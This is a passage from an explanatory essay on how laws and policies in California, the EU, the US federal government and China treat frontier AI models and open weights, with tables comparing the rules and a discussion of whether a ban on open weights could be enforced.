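A company can also change a commitment when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its two risk reports of 2026. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, makes the more serious charge that the third version of its policy dropped its promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. He adds that a separate compliance framework sets no binding rules for how the company uses models internally.

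*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Amodei's reply. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility and lists costly steps Anthropic has taken for safety, such as delaying Mythos. He also says the company has since seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. If so, the May 2025 protections look better in hindsight.

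Wanting flexibility is reasonable, because a threshold written in 2023 may describe a test that every model now passes. But if a developer can revise the threshold, the test and the response whenever it likes, critics can't hold it to its plan. One compromise is to let companies update tests freely but require them to announce any weaker threshold or response well before the model it would affect is ready. If companies only promised this voluntarily, critics couldn't hold them to that either. A law could enforce the requirement, but it would have to be in force before month 4 to help in the timing example.

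## What governments have done

By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed laws that make some of the AI companies' voluntary commitments mandatory, and Congress was considering several more. None of these laws requires proof that a model has already harmed someone. Under most of them, whether a developer must run tests or publish information depends on a crude measure the developer knows in advance, usually the computing power used in training. Laws and bills that let a government block a particular model generally require more, such as a finding that the model itself is too dangerous. The laws differ much more in how they treat open weights.

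### California

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down before training it, and to assess before release whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable, even if no such harm had ever occurred.

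The bill did not exempt open models, and it would have been harder on them than on closed ones. Developers would have had to consider the risk from copies that other people had fine-tuned, unless those people had used a very large amount of computing power. The main concession to open models was that the shutdown requirement would have applied only to copies the developer still controlled.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he rejected a solution not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

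A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold. His objection to size as a measure of danger applies to both bills, so the more important change was probably in what the law demands. SB 53 follows the California Report in relying on disclosure:

- Every developer of a model above the threshold has to publish basic information about it by the time of release.
- Developers with revenue above $500 million a year also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.
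- Developers have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

As with other process rules, a mistake in the threshold does little damage, but each company also sets its own risk thresholds. A company that weakens its framework has 30 days to publish a justification, so the public may learn of the change after it takes effect. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that lawmakers traded away safety and liability provisions.

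Under SB 53, publishing weights counts as deploying a model, so an open-weight developer must make the same disclosures as a closed one. The law doesn't stop either from releasing a dangerous model.

New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws and California's SB 53 all rest on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. IAPP's *A view from DC* puts the states' maximum penalties at between $1 million and $3 million, which is small for companies with billions in revenue. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The bills in Washington already borrow many of SB 53's definitions.

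### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, explicitly exempts open models from some requirements. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation for regulators and customers that the Act requires of other developers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

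Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a model doesn't qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions if its licence forbids commercial use or restricts use by companies with very many users, even if its developer calls it "open". Meta's Llama licences have contained the second kind of restriction.

The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer then has to test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The developer can try to rebut the presumption but has to supply the arguments, which is a mild form of the precautionary shift in the burden of proof.

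A distilled model can be very capable and still fall below the computing threshold. The Act partly deals with this by letting the Commission designate such a model as a systemic risk, based on criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. Most companies that adapt an open model don't have these duties. Under the guidelines, they generally become responsible as providers only if their changes use more than a third of the computing power of the original training.

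These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and evaluate a model, and it can require safety measures if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

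A recall can't remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already made, so the Commission has to act before release. It has a chance to do so because the Act requires developers to notify it within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will, though they don't need approval to publish.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. The proposal did not change the open-source exemption or the computing threshold.

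### American policy without a statute

The US federal government began with an explicitly evidence-based policy on open model weights. In July 2024, under President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that there wasn't enough evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting open models. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds and keep the option of acting later.

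President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more favorable to open release. It left the decision to publish weights to developers but said the government should create a "supportive environment" for open models, partly by making it easier for start-ups and universities to get computing power. The plan also called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, but it didn't require developers to pass a test.

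By July 2026 the US administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models. Masnick (2026), in Techdirt, compared the arguments for it to those used against the Chinese-owned app TikTok. Congress has so far preferred promoting American open models to banning Chinese ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would encourage people to adopt American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

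Federal oversight of new models has become stricter, mostly without new legislation. Around the start of June, Trump signed an executive order on voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The plan the White House presented in August exempted American open-weight models from these reviews.

The government also used older laws to compel a company. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the resulting shutdown affected every customer because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

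By December the reviews may no longer have been voluntary in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that the White House's task force on advanced AI, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The disadvantage of this approach is that people outside the government can't easily tell what evidence is enough to delay a model. A statute would at least set a standard that companies and critics could argue about.

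### How the bills in Congress became stronger

The first major federal draft of the year, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, appeared on 4 June. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it included many of the safety provisions in state laws. It would have allowed much larger fines, up to $1 million per violation per day, but would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

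In September, Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating over a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would also let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government should have or who should test the models.

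Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. This criticism conflicts with the accusation that Anthropic seeks strict rules to keep out competitors, though a company can also try to capture regulation by weakening it.

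By early December there were three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest proposal, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, and the only one with formal support from both parties. Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

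CAISI could also limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight. In effect, it could forbid fully automated AI research. This resembles the speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, but regulators would still have to decide what the limit should be.

Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, which could be too late for the capabilities that prompted the bill. The exception is the power to issue emergency orders, which would take effect almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a targeted power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That is a high standard of proof for a power meant to cover the period before routine testing begins. A model might be dangerous enough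 to fail the future testing standards but still not meet the standard for an emergency order.

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the evaluations. Licensing puts the greatest burden on the developer, because the model stays unreleased until it is approved. For open weights, this has the advantage that an unanswered question delays publication, when the developer could otherwise publish without answering it.

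**The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive. Representative Trahan's revised version also relies on independent verifiers but has no binding federal safety standards. The original July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows in more detail how such a law could treat open weights.

### Developers' objections and the text

Supporters of open weights worry that a law could make releasing them impossible without explicitly banning it. Masnick made this accusation about Anthropic's proposals in July. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights. The group argued that they benefit industries of all kinds, including by lowering costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

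The July text of the FRONTIER Act doesn't prohibit open release. Its security requirements cover only "nonpublic" weights, so a developer wouldn't violate them by publishing a model. But publication can count as a "substantial modification" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This is reasonable because a model that was safe behind filters may not be safe without them.

The objection that such laws burden small developers is also mostly wrong about this text. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and adds financial thresholds, measured over three years:

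| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties in the July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also undergo assessment by a licensed verifier |

These duties would apply only to companies that meet both financial thresholds, so most start-ups would be exempt, while a company the size of Meta would presumably face all of them. As with Anthropic's proposed thresholds, the drawback is that a start-up could publish a dangerous model unchecked. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though better training methods will probably let smaller companies build dangerous models with less computing power.

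The bill also addresses the complaint that regulators ignore the benefits of openness. A verifier would have to consider whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This test could be very permissive. On a literal reading, a hypothetical model with $10 billion in benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe would pass, because the expected damage is $5 billion.

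The bill is less clear about marginal risk. Like SB 53, it excludes information already public in a similar form, unless the source is another general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's. However, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available". A developer could argue that anything an existing open model can do is publicly available, in which case the baseline would rise with every open release. Lawmakers could prevent this by adding the same exception for AI models to the definition.

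Open-weight developers have the strongest case against the SAFE AI Act's liability rule, which would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the rule also covered copies that strangers had fine-tuned, an open-weight developer could be liable for systems it can't monitor or shut down. Exempting developers from all liability for modified copies would also be a mistake, since people will predictably try to remove a model's safeguards. A better rule might hold the developer responsible for modifications it could reasonably have tested before release.

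Neither the announcement of the SAFE AI Act nor Hashim, Irwin and Ford's comparison of the three bills mentions an exemption for open weights. The standards would determine whether open models could pass. For example, no open-weight model could comply if CAISI required every developer to be able to withdraw its model, but many could if it required only that a model be safe enough after hostile fine-tuning.

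### China

In a speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". His next point was about risk awareness, security and control, and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. For this reason, Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with observers who took the call for openness as a decision to support open weights whatever the risks. The phrase about openness also dates from a 2017 plan, written before modern language models existed.

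China's 2023 regulation on generative AI reflects the same tension, committing the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". It applies to services offered to the public in mainland China, and requires a security assessment and registration for those that could influence public opinion. These rules are much better suited to controlling the output of domestic chatbots than the use of downloaded model weights by people abroad.

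Webster points out that the Chinese government has the power to stop companies from publishing weights. It evidently didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open release also benefits China by putting Chinese technology into products around the world and undercutting expensive American models, and it may bring business to Chinese cloud companies. Developers with too few chips to serve many customers can let others run their models.

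Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this policy. The most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and the government closely monitors the platforms a dissident would need to reach people. A cyber threat to China's own interests is a more plausible reason for ending it. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, which may help explain why the policy is still in place.

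If that explanation is right, China's policy also depends on evidence, but the government hasn't published a threshold. Its support for open weights could therefore end abruptly if a model is dangerous enough, and American companies that depend on Chinese models should plan for that.

### Could a ban on open weights work?

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether anyone could implement a ban and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. A rule against publishing a new model is fairly easy to enforce, because one company holds the weights and has a lot to lose, but a ban on a model that is already public is much harder to enforce.

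In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone posted them on a file-sharing network, and they kept spreading despite Meta's requests for their removal. The US government could order American platforms such as Hugging Face to take down a banned model, but an American could still download it from ModelScope, a similar platform that Alibaba runs in China, or get a copy from someone else.

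A ban would still bind American cloud providers. The largest models need expensive hardware, so criminals would also find them harder to run without those providers. But criminals could rent computers abroad, use stolen accounts or choose a smaller model. A ban would therefore protect American developers from competition more effectively than it would stop cyberattacks.

Export controls have a similar limit, because American rules generally don't cover technology that anyone can freely obtain. The government could therefore make Anthropic get a licence before letting foreigners use a hosted model, while a company that gave the same model to everyone might not need one. For the same reason, the Biden administration left out published weights when it introduced controls on the weights of the most advanced models in January 2025. The Trump administration announced the end of those controls that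 May, before they took effect. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

In 2020 the Commerce Department extended its export controls to certain computer files for 3D-printing guns, even if someone had posted them on the internet. It could do the same for dangerous model weights, which might deter American companies from publishing them. But it wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing its own model, and files for printed guns still circulate online.

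Courts might also strike down a ban under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker for weights, since nobody can read them as they would a program. Even if weights are speech, the government can regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court treated code as speech but upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs.

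If courts followed *Corley*, the government would need an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas, and couldn't restrict much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court has said that the harms in such cases must be "real, not merely conjectural", so courts would have to weigh the evidence of harm. A test showing that a particular model can break into well-defended networks would probably be much more persuasive than a general fear of Chinese models. But the government wouldn't have to wait for a catastrophe. When the Court upheld the law against TikTok in January 2025, it gave considerable weight to the government's predictions about national security.

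Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for model weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The classic precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, which requires the censor to decide quickly and to go to court and prove its case. Under the Senate negotiators' plan, the company would have to sue instead. Courts have relaxed these requirements for permits unrelated to content, so the plan might survive a legal challenge, but a short deadline and prompt judicial review would improve its chances. They would also protect developers from an agency that delays a model indefinitely without deciding that it is dangerous.

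The United States could probably restrict the first publication of a dangerous American model if it had evidence about that specific model and followed fair procedures. It can't do the same for a Chinese model without the Chinese government's help, so an agreement with China is more valuable than a ban on downloads.

### The rules compared

| Law or policy | Status in December 2026 | What triggers a duty or a block | Treatment of open weights |
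|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Computing power and cost for safety duties; an unreasonable risk of critical harm for a ban on release | No exemption; developers had to consider most fine-tuned copies |
| SB 53, California | In force | Computing power, plus revenue for the fuller duties; no power to block | Release allowed, with the same disclosures as for closed models |
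| AI Act, EU | Duties for general-purpose models in force; the Commission can enforce them | Computing power or designation for safety duties; serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation for further safety measures | Partial exemption, which ends at systemic risk |
| US federal policy | Officially voluntary reviews, plus export controls | Advanced cyber abilities for reviews; a national security judgement for export controls | Officially encouraged; the August plan exempted American open models from review |
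| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government tests and standards; unacceptable danger for a block | No exemption announced |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval required before any advanced model's release | No exemption announced |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed; revised since July | In the July text, computing power and company size for duties, and a comparison of benefits with catastrophic risk | In the July text, allowed, but publication can require a new assessment |
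| China | Regulation of public services in force; no published threshold for weights | Offering a service to the public; official discretion over releases | Encouraged, but the government can stop a release |
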